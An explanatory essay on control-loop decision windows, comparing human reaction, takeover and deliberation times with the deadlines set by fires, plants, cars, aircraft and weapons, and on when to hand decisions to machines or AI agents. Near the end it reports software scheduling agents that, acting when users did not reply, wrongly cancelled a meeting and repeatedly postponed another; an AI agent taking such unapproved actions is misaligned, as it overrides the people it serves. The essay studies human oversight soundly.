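# Decision timescales across domains and which control loops need machine-speed action

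## Control loops and the time they leave for a decision

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do about it, acting, and sensing the result. Thermostats, power grids, pacemakers, stock exchanges and warships all use them. In many such loops a machine acts without waiting for a person, and the people who build or defend these systems usually say that a person would be too slow. Anyone can check this claim by measuring the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible damage. That time is a few thousandths of a second in some loops and several hours in others, yet people sometimes cite speed to defend automating the slower ones too. Checking the claim has become more pressing as companies and armed forces hand decisions to AI systems, often for the same stated reason.

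A room thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the temperature the householder chose. This comparison is the only decision in the loop. If the room is too cold, the controller switches on the boiler, the room warms, and the sensor registers the change, which starts the next cycle. Engineers call this return of the result feedback. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, so it runs for a set time regardless of the room's temperature. A control-engineering textbook from Pearson likewise distinguishes closed loops, in which the controller uses a measurement of the output to work out its next action, from open loops, in which it does not.

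People can fill any of these places. A driver who watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal closes a loop with eyes, brain and foot, and cruise control replaces all three. Machines that make decisions differ enormously in speed. A thermostat uses fixed logic, meaning rules or circuits set in advance that respond the same way each time, which can be almost instantaneous. A general-purpose AI model, which reasons over text, images or other data, takes anything from under a second to many minutes to answer. A deadline that is too short for a person may therefore be too short for an AI model as well, even if a machine with fixed logic could meet it.

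### The decision window

Deciding never gets all the time there is. Something has to notice the problem first, and the chosen action takes time to work. The decision window is what remains:

decision window = time from onset to irreversible harm − detection time − action time

A house fire gives the formula some numbers. In 2004 NIST, the U.S. standards institute, burned real furniture in real houses to see whether smoke alarms still gave people enough warning. The average time available for escape from a flaming fire had fallen to three minutes, from 17 minutes in the original tests of the 1970s. (Those were the so-called Indiana Dunes tests, which, as NIST (2008) recounts, the institute had sponsored under its old name, the National Bureau of Standards.)

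Suppose the three minutes start when the alarm sounds, so they exclude detection, and a family needs 90 seconds to collect two children and get down the stairs. That leaves 90 seconds to decide whether the fire is real, whether to look for the cat, and which way to leave. With 17 minutes, the same family would have had 15.5 minutes to decide. The total time fell to a little over a sixth of what it had been, but the decision window fell to less than a tenth, because getting out still takes 90 seconds. If the family needs three and a half minutes to get out, the window is negative, and deciding faster won't help, though an earlier alarm or a shorter way out might.

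Process engineers, who run refineries and chemical plants, have long worked with these quantities under other names. They call the whole span the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, follows the international safety standard IEC 61508 in defining it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. The decision window is close to what EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines as the time between an alarm sounding and the moment when someone has to act to prevent the consequences. Despite its name, this is the time available to the operator, which may be more or less than the time the operator takes.

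Detection and action can take a surprising amount of the available time. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) divides the process safety time at the trip set point, the reading at which an automatic shutdown begins. The remaining time has to cover the sensor, the logic, the transmission of the signal and the final element, typically a valve that has to close. Each of these adds latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, and some sensors have built-in delays long enough to matter. Replacing a slow valve with a fast one leaves more time for the decision.

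Deciding when "irreversible harm" begins also involves a choice. In the magazine's definitions, the window ends when the plant reaches its design limit, before a vessel would burst. Engineers end it there to keep a margin. The number of seconds a loop is said to leave depends on the end point chosen, so it helps to know which one was used.

Whether 90 seconds is enough depends on what a person must do in that time. A person needs far less time to make a prepared response to an expected signal (reaction time) than to understand an unfamiliar situation and choose among options (deliberation time).

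### Human approval and human supervision

There are two common ways to keep a person involved in a loop that a machine mostly runs: human approval, where the machine waits for a person's consent before acting, and human supervision, where it acts unless a person stops it. The literature tends to call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a better pair of images, a gate and a switch. They point out that the two are adjacent on an older scale of levels of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. In their view, moving from the first level to the second changes the kind of role the person has, because the person's silence now counts as consent.

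What happens if the person does nothing distinguishes a gate from a switch. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes a hypothetical case in which a drone's software predicts that a target vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorize a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. The request looked like a gate but was a switch, because the drone fired without an answer, and it gave the operator only fifteen seconds for a question that called for deliberation.

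A person may be able to supervise a control loop that is much too fast to approve step by step, because only approval adds the person's thinking time to every cycle. Cruise control adjusts the throttle many times a minute, and a car could not hold its speed if the driver had to approve each adjustment. The driver can still supervise the system quite well, because if it goes wrong, the car takes some seconds to reach a dangerous speed, which gives the driver time to brake. The time a supervisor has to act depends on how fast harm builds up over many cycles, which may be slow even when each cycle is quick.

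This no longer works when a single cycle can do something irreversible. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which finishes before anyone could correct it. A person can still set the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, review how the brakes behaved, and revise the settings. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight and count it as a form of oversight in its own right. It cannot change a stop already in progress, only later ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking their own actions. If an agent asks its user only after doing something irreversible, the question informs the user but gives them no control over the action.

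Supervision has its own weakness because people are bad at watching for rare events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest but slowest arrangement, and supervision as dependent on vigilance that fades over time. Even if a loop leaves enough time to intervene, that time is of little use once the supervisor has stopped watching.

### What sets the deadline

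Some deadlines depend on physical processes, such as a fire spreading, a current heating a wire, or an aircraft approaching a hillside. Engineers can allow more time for a decision with better insulation or earlier detection, but regulation cannot change how fast these processes happen.

An opponent sets some deadlines and has every reason to make them short. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have a human-supervised automatic mode, for attacks that come with too little warning for a person to respond to each one. A commercial rival can also create a short deadline. When two trading firms want the same bargain, the faster one gets it. This deadline exists only because the other firm is fast, and it would disappear if a rule slowed both firms equally. The slower firm misses a profit, which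 is a real harm to it but a different kind of harm from a house fire.

Organisations set some deadlines themselves, and a refinery's trip set point is at least partly one of them. PTQ describes a steam plant whose engineers used a simulation to test a shutdown with a deliberate time delay. The delay gave the ordinary control system a chance to recover from a milder failure, so the plant could avoid a false activation, an automatic action taken when none was needed, without weakening its protection against the severe case. The old setting had allowed less time than the plant's physics did. Military procedure, by contrast, may shorten the time available. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI's growing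 part in identifying targets compresses the time available to intervene. If they are right, some of that pressure comes from the military's own tools and choice of pace, not only from the enemy.

Deadlines set by a customer's patience are the most flexible. A shopper at a till will wait a few seconds for a card payment to clear, and someone typing to a helpdesk may wait a minute or two. These limits matter commercially, but a business can often extend them by promising to reply the next day, which isn't possible when responding to a fire.

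One loop can have several of these deadlines at once, and people quote the tightest. A reader learns more by asking who could extend that deadline and what would happen if they did.

### Latency and decision volume

None of these deadlines depends on decision volume, which is the number of decisions per hour or day. People often confuse volume with speed, because a busy system and an urgent one both feel fast to the people working in them.

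*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, dozens of items an hour. At 40 items an hour and 90 seconds per approval, approving every item would take her the whole hour, and she would gain nothing by delegating. She stops approving them to save time. No deadline forces her out of the loop, since hardly any of the emails have to go out within 90 seconds and most could wait until the next day.

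Extra staff would fix her problem. Four assistants can approve four times as many emails as one, at four times the cost, so whether to hire them is an economic question. But even a thousand assistants could not meet a 50-millisecond deadline, because each one would still take too long to respond.

Latency and volume problems do interact. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review before the military develops or fields most autonomous weapons, but exempts certain operator-supervised ones that defend bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack is a latency problem, while a saturation attack is a volume problem that becomes a latency problem. Suppose each incoming missile leaves an operator 20 seconds and each decision takes 10. One operator can deal with two missiles that arrive together, but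 will be late for a third. A second operator would help if there is room for one and they can divide the targets, so it is still useful to know whether the problem started as latency or volume.

Data on AI agents suggest that the volume of actions accounts for much of the decline in human approval that is attributed to speed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users switched approval off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, apparently by choice, in work where a pause seldom does any harm. Anthropic also found human involvement in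 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks given to its models and 67% on complex ones. One of the two explanations it offers is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The figures come from a single company and mostly from software work, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or power grids.

Speed is only one of several reasons to automate. Scharre and Horowitz list better reaction time alongside greater safety and reliability, savings on personnel, and the ability to keep working when communications fail. Any of these may be a good reason. But people can dispute claimed savings, whereas the claim that no human could react in time tends to end the argument, which makes it tempting even when it is false. For each field, we therefore need to ask which loops have deadlines too short for a person, and in which loops speed is cited in place of another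 reason. That means comparing the time a loop leaves for a decision with the time a person takes. The time available varies across loops by some eleven orders of magnitude.

| Order of magnitude | A loop on that scale |
|---|---|
| Microseconds | High-frequency trading |
| Milliseconds | Protective relay on a power line |
| Tenths of a second | Automatic emergency braking in a car |
| Seconds | Implanted defibrillator |
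| Tens of seconds | Collision avoidance between aircraft |
| Minutes | Escape from a house fire |
| Hours | Closing a storm-surge barrier |
| Days | Evacuation ahead of a hurricane |

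## How long people take to react, understand and decide

People respond fastest when they know which signal is coming and have only one thing to do about it. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured this simple reaction time in 1,469 New Zealand adults. Participants kept a finger on a mouse button and pressed it whenever a bull's-eye appeared on the screen, every second or two. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted monitor and mouse delays. People aged 59 to 65 were only about 21 milliseconds slower than those aged 18 to 24. Averages in other large studies range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slower computer equipment explains part of the difference.

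Someone at a real control panel will rarely do as well, because the participants had practised, were looking at the screen, and already had a finger on the button. Even so, they gave no valid response to about 3% of the signals. Training and better equipment can bring a person closer to a fifth of a second but not far below it.

### Choosing among known responses

Having to choose between responses adds time. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that the added time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the form of the Hick-Hyman law in recent use:

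T = T₀ + a log₂ N

Here T is the average reaction time and N is the number of equally likely alternatives. T₀ is the time that doesn't depend on N, such as the time to see the signal and move a finger, and a is the time added each time N doubles. Hick's own version was T = a log₂(N + 1). The extra 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes, as *Information Theory and Cognition* explains. Hick drew partly on experiments from 1885, in which people rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched a numeral.

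According to the reference entry *Hick's Law*, Hick measured a rate of about five bits per second, so the constant *a* in his formula is about 0.2 seconds. For one possible signal, the formula gives 0.2 × log₂ 2 = 0.2 seconds, close to the simple reaction time above. It gives 0.4 seconds for three signals and 0.6 for seven. An operator with ten lamps and a button for each would need 0.2 × log₂ 11, or about 0.7 seconds.

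The law has held up well. *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) reports a replication with new stimuli. But practice weakens the effect, and the number of choices may make no difference in well-trained people, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

Hick's law also applies only when the person already knows which response goes with which signal. Nobody can weigh a thousand unfamiliar courses of action in the two seconds the formula would give for that many options. People making that kind of decision spend most of the time finding out what is happening.

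### Taking back control of a car

The most thorough research on how long people take to react, understand and decide is on drivers of automated cars. When the automation reaches its limits, the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound or a message, and the driver has to resume driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

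Much of this variation has identifiable causes. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They also responded faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A slow average may only reflect low urgency, in which case it is poor evidence that a person could not have met a shorter deadline.

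Takeover time usually ends with the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which a driver can make without knowing what is on the road. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested how quickly drivers gain that knowledge. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicate how fast each was going. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers took to steer steadily again on a simulated motorway, and Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, did the same on a simulated city road.

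| What the driver has achieved | Typical time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the other task | 0.5 s | Lu and colleagues, from an earlier simulator study |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Lu and colleagues, from the same study |
| First steering or braking input | 2.7 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| Knowing where the other cars are | 7–12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Judging their relative speeds | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
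| Steady speed and steering, city road | 8–10 s | Gruden and colleagues |
| Steady position in the lane, motorway | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

The two figures for steady driving disagree partly because the researchers measured different things on different roads. Gruden and colleagues also cite experiments in which drivers took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average to say "stable", meaning they felt in full control. Drivers seem to need anywhere from ten seconds to most of a minute to reach steady driving. If a car maker quotes the time it takes to put hands on the wheel, that figure therefore covers only a small part of the time the driver needs.

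Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness helps to explain the gap. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who sees a van in the left-hand mirror has reached the first level. The driver reaches the second by realising that the van blocks the only way round an obstacle, and the third by working out whether it will pass in time. This last step requires judging the van's speed, and people in Lu and colleagues' experiment were still getting better at that after 20 seconds.

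Drivers can act before they get that far, but they may act badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the whole cause, since urgent situations produce both quick responses and crashes, but a fast response still isn't necessarily a good one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* uses driver studies to argue for a five-second minimum for lethal decisions, which is a large extrapolation from evidence about motorway driving.

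### Waiting for something that rarely happens

The participants in most of these experiments knew that something would happen, but a person supervising a reliable machine may wait weeks for an event. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on this problem, which had worried the Royal Air Force because its radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours and were asked to report occasional double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

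People also miss things because they are rare, even in short sessions. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A good automated system rarely fails, so its supervisor is also looking for something rare.

Boredom and trust in automation make people even slower to react outside the laboratory. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, attribute complacency among military operators to monotony, fatigue and long stable periods with few critical decisions. They recommend regular practice with simulated emergencies. The Auto Wire (2026) reported on two crashes in which drivers using hands-free systems were looking away and the cars' safeguards did not intervene soon enough.

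Making people look does not ensure that they act in time. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. They had seen it but had not understood in time that they needed to act, which in Endsley's terms is perception without comprehension.

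Applying laboratory times to a real surprise is risky. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled put each person through several conditions, and repetition speeds people up. The averages are also too low because they exclude participants who never responded. But a simulator carries no danger, so some people may respond more slowly there than they would on a road.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of only 1.14 seconds. Most of the drivers were probably the manufacturers' own test drivers, who were paid to watch for trouble. An ordinary driver meeting a first failure after months of faultless automation is in a very different state, so neither this average nor those from simulators describe that driver well. Zhang and colleagues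 suggest that simulator results are more trustworthy about the direction of an effect than about its size. We can therefore be fairly confident that holding a phone slows a driver down, but less confident that it adds 1.3 seconds.

Some warnings come too late by any of these figures. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. In that time a person can press a button with a finger already on it, but can't find the steering wheel.

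### Rules for nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers allow people far more time to respond. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, sets the minimum time a designer must allow for an operator's action if a plant's safety analysis is to count on it. Part of that time is for noticing and diagnosing the event, and this part is longer for rarer and more serious accidents. The rest is for carrying out the action, and it increases with the number of controls the operator has to use. If the action is needed sooner, the designer has to automate it.

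Many designers and regulators also use rounder figures. Safety analysts for older American reactors often assume that operators do nothing useful for the first ten minutes, while German and British analysts have long assumed 30. Some newer designs allow much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident without operator action. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must be safe even if they don't.

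The evidence for the ten- and 30-minute figures is mixed. Engineers wrote an early draft of the standard in the 1970s, largely from professional judgement. To check it, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected response times in the early 1980s from control-room crews in training simulators and from records of real incidents. That is better evidence than most fields have, although crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The figures are conventions with a safety margin, and no experiment shows that operators become reliable at a particular minute.

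The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why the margin is there. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but within about five minutes the operators had cut the flow back because a misleading water-level reading had convinced them that the system was too full. Closing a backup valve would have stopped the leak, but nobody did so for two hours and 20 minutes, until a supervisor who had just arrived suspected what was wrong. The operators had reacted quickly, but it took more than two hours for anyone to understand the problem, which is longer than even a 30-minute rule would have allowed.

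### Alarms per hour

Operators at Three Mile Island also faced more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes. Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem, and their alarm-management standards, ISA-18.2 in the United States and IEC 62682 internationally, cover both how quickly operators must respond and how many decisions they have to make. Every alarm must require a response from the operator and allow enough time for it. If the action has to come sooner than a person can manage, the plant needs an automatic response.

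ISA-18.2 treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as probably acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. At six an hour, the operator has ten minutes on average to notice each alarm, find the right display, work out the cause, act, and check that the action worked, and at 12 an hour only five. These limits apply to operators who have to think about each alarm. An operator who only had to press a button could deal with hundreds an hour.

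Recommended limits on alarm rates rest mostly on experience in control rooms. In the 1990s Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned a survey of alarm systems and their operators, partly because of an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The survey informed EEMUA's widely used guide to alarm systems. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the refinery's two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. They might have handled many of those alarms one at a time, but they had no time to work out which ones mattered.

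When analysts count an operator's response to an alarm as one of a plant's layers of protection, they commonly assume that it will fail about one time in ten, even if the alarm is clear and the operator has ample time. This figure is a rounded estimate, but unlike average response times, it accounts for people sometimes doing the wrong thing or nothing at all.

### Decisions by groups

Groups are slower still because someone has to reach the members, explain the situation and let them disagree. This can take minutes if everyone is already in the room, or days if they are not. The accident at Three Mile Island had been under way for more than two days when Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. He had spent much of that time trying to get consistent information from the company running the plant and federal officials.

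A group that needs all its members has to wait for the slowest. Suppose five officials must agree, and each has an 80% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. If they answer independently, all five will answer in time in 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Letting any one of them decide raises the figure to 99.97%, but the decision may then be made without the other four opinions.

Advisers' opinions can be worth waiting for. When American analysts found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards air strikes. They argued in secret for six days before Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. With only an hour to decide, he might well have ordered the air strikes. The advisers used those six days to change their minds, so it would be odd to treat the time as latency that a faster system should have removed.

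### The slow end of the range

Most of the figures above are averages, and a loop designed for the median operator fails half the time. Designing for the mean helps only a little. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the fast end and a minority taking much longer.

Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then about 2.8 seconds, and two drivers in five take longer than that. To give 95% of drivers enough time, the car has to warn them 5.7 seconds ahead. For 99% it needs 8 seconds, and for 99.9% nearly 12, more than four times the mean. Even then, one takeover in a thousand takes longer than the warning allows, which adds up to many takeovers across a national fleet.

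Real drivers may vary even more when the situation isn't urgent. In a simulator experiment at the University of Southampton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in non-critical conditions, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Neville Stanton, one of the researchers, urged designers to accommodate the full range rather than the mean or median.

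Designers can't simply choose a very long warning, though. Liang and colleagues warn that a driver may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, and that a car's sensors may not detect hazards far enough ahead to give one. They found recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds in the literature. The average recommendation left about 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of it was margin.

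Some drivers never respond at all. Zhang and colleagues caution that their averages cannot predict crashes, because an extreme case, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, may cause a crash. No warning time is long enough for that driver, so the car must also be able to stop safely by itself.

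## How to work out whether a loop needs a machine

Suppose a bearing fails in a large factory machine, and the machine will wreck itself eight seconds later unless someone stops it. A sensor takes one second to detect the fault and sound an alarm, and the machine takes two seconds to stop. That leaves a decision window of five seconds. The chance that the operator acts in time is the share of human response times shorter than that window.

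If these times follow a log-normal curve, like the takeover times above, with a median of 4 seconds and a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the operator is in time for about two faults out of three. The natural logarithm of 5/4 is 0.223, which divided by 0.5 gives 0.446, and about 67% of a normal distribution lies below that value.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* makes a similar comparison for cars whose automated steering fails without warning. The researchers classified failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. They then used the variation between and within drivers to simulate how real failures would end.

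### Late action against false activation

An automatic stop would never be late, but it would also halt production for every false alarm. Let a wrecked machine cost 100 and a needless stop cost 5, in thousands of dollars, say. Assume for now that the automatic stop always works in time, that the operator recognises every false alarm, and that an operator who responds to a real alarm in time always makes the right choice. If p is the share of alarms that are real, the average losses per alarm are:

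operator: p × 0.33 × 100

automatic stop: (1 − p) × 5

The two are equal when p is about 13%. Above that share the automatic stop loses less, and below it the operator does. In general:

break-even share = F / (F + L × M)

F is the cost of a false activation, M is the cost of a missed event, and L is the chance that the person is late. If the decision window grows from 5 to 15 seconds and the people and costs stay the same, L falls from 33% to 0.4%. The break-even share rises to about 92%, so at least that share of alarms must be real for speed to justify the automatic stop.

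When a person would always be too late (L = 100%), the break-even share is 4.8%. If fewer than 4.8% of alarms are real, the factory would lose less by ignoring them than by letting a machine act on them. Showing that no human could react in time is therefore not enough to justify automation.

Detectors of rare events can fall below these thresholds. Suppose a fault is present at one check in 10,000, and the sensor catches 99% of faults while giving a false alarm at only 0.1% of the other checks. Only 9% of its alarms are real, which isn't enough to justify the automatic stop in the five-second case. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the same problem in real warning systems. When hazards are rare, reducing missed events increases false alarms, and operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the system.

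The example also assumes that all the harm happens at the eighth second, but damage often builds up gradually. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that as delay reduces what an action can save, the decision-maker needs to be more confident before the action is worth taking. If half the damage to the machine has already happened, stopping it saves only 50, and the threshold for acting at all rises from 4.8% to 9%.

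### When the person or the machine errs

Operators also make mistakes in the time they have. Suppose the operator wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, the failure rate analysts commonly assume for alarm responses, and stops the machine for one false alarm in five. The break-even share then falls from 13% to 9% with a five-second window, and from 92% to 28% with a 15-second window.

The operator with 15 seconds is still hardly ever late, so misjudgement causes almost all of that fall. The factory may be right to automate the stop, but the reason would be accuracy, and better training or a clearer display might remove that reason. The machine's mistakes matter just as much. If the automatic stop also fails one time in ten, the break-even share goes back up to about 92%.

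This calculation builds on *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which proposed comparing the expected value of giving a task to a person with that of giving it to a machine. The method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the loss from a wrong decision and the gain from a right one, and the prior probability of a failure. It compares accuracy and leaves out response speed, but lateness is easy to include by counting a person's late response as a miss.

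*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applies similar reasoning to a car that detects sudden braking ahead and can either warn the driver or brake by itself. Automatic braking prevents a crash only if the computer recognises the danger and notices that the driver isn't braking. A warning also needs the driver to respond in time. If the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and notices that the driver isn't braking 99% of the time, automatic braking works in 94% of cases. If 67% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning works in 63% of cases.

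Automatic braking does more harm when the computer is wrong, because the car behind may run into a car that brakes unnecessarily. Waiting for more information would reduce the computer's errors, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning leaves the driver less time. They also report simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to let it block a lane change they wanted to make.

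It is much safer to assume that a machine will always act in time if it runs fixed logic than if it runs a general-purpose AI model. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 18 simulated robot tasks with deadlines, such as stopping milk from boiling over or catching a falling cup. At real-time speed every agent scored zero, while people controlling the same robot arms remotely scored 85%. In two of the three groups of tasks, the time available to act averaged about 20 seconds. The fastest type of agent took about 12 seconds per decision with one of the models tested, which left time for one decision, but a task usually needed several decisions and movements in a row. Even when the researchers counted only a hundredth of the agents' computing time, the best agent scored 51%, so slowness was not its only problem.

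### Handing over as time runs out

The factory could also sound the alarm, give the operator the full five seconds to reject it, and stop the machine only if the operator doesn't answer. If one alarm in five is real, the average loss per alarm is 6.6 with the operator alone, 4.0 with an immediate stop, and 1.3 with the delayed stop. The delayed stop loses least because the operator has time to reject two-thirds of the false alarms and the automatic stop deals with every real one.

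This is human supervision. Under the original assumptions, it beats the immediate stop whatever share of alarms is real, and it beats the operator alone once more than 4.8% are real. But it requires that the machine lose nothing by waiting and that the operator still be paying attention.

Letting a machine decide when its user doesn't answer in time can work badly if the machine chooses poorly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that the three researchers built to arrange meetings for a research group. An early version asked its user what to do and decided for itself if no answer came within five minutes. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting this way. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

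Their replacement weighed four things: the quality of the decision the person would probably make, the chance of getting an answer at a given moment, the cost of having waited until then, and the costs and benefits of changing the schedule, for example by postponing the meeting. In simplified form, and with the schedule left as it is, the expected value of asking a person is:

∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

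P(t) is how likely an answer is at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that answer, and W(t) is how much is lost by waiting until then. The agent compared the value of waiting for an answer with the value of deciding by itself and the value of asking first and taking over later.

The best choice can change within seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue into the air. The usual rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue. The crew works out V1 beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start closing the throttles.

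Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. He calculated the expected loss after an alert and found that the pilot should decide well below V1, while the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. This result comes from a model and doesn't specify exactly where the handover should fall for a particular aircraft.

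Changing the display helps too. An "engine failure" alert means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999), Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that a message reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional warning. Inagaki reports that decisions were still less accurate with these messages than when authority could shift between pilot and computer.

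Pilots also save time by deciding in advance. Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered* describes how airline crews rehearse responses to "no-time threats" and discuss them before departure. The airline pilot who wrote it once hesitated during a low-speed rejected take-off, wanting to diagnose the problem first. A briefing lets the crew deliberate while the aircraft is still parked, so their response on the runway can be closer to a reaction.

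### Automating part of a loop

A machine can do some of the tasks involved in responding to an engine failure on take-off without doing all of them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed deciding separately how far to automate each of four stages.

| Stage | During a take-off |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors detect a loss of thrust |
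| Analysing it | A computer checks whether the engine has failed |
| Choosing an action | A display shows "Go" or "Abort" |
| Carrying it out | The throttles close |

Each stage can have its own level on the ten-level scale that Baum and Laux drew on. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a level 6.5, which he and two colleagues introduced in 1997, where the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it. This level is meant for emergencies that leave no time for a veto, and the announcement is meant to at least keep the action from surprising the operator.

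Automating the stages around a decision can remove the need to automate the decision itself. If faster sensing and a faster brake reduce the time for detection and action in the factory from 3 seconds to 1, the operator has 7 seconds to respond and does so in time for 87% of faults. If a clearer display also reduces the median response time from 4 seconds to 2.5, the operator is in time for 98%. With both changes, the break-even share rises from 13% to 72%, and the operator still makes every decision.

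Sometimes a loop needs a machine only for its last stage, carrying out the decision. When a Boeing 757 received a ground-proximity warning near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the crew immediately applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. The plane crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. The crew had already made the right decision in time, so automatic retraction would have completed it without taking the decision from them.

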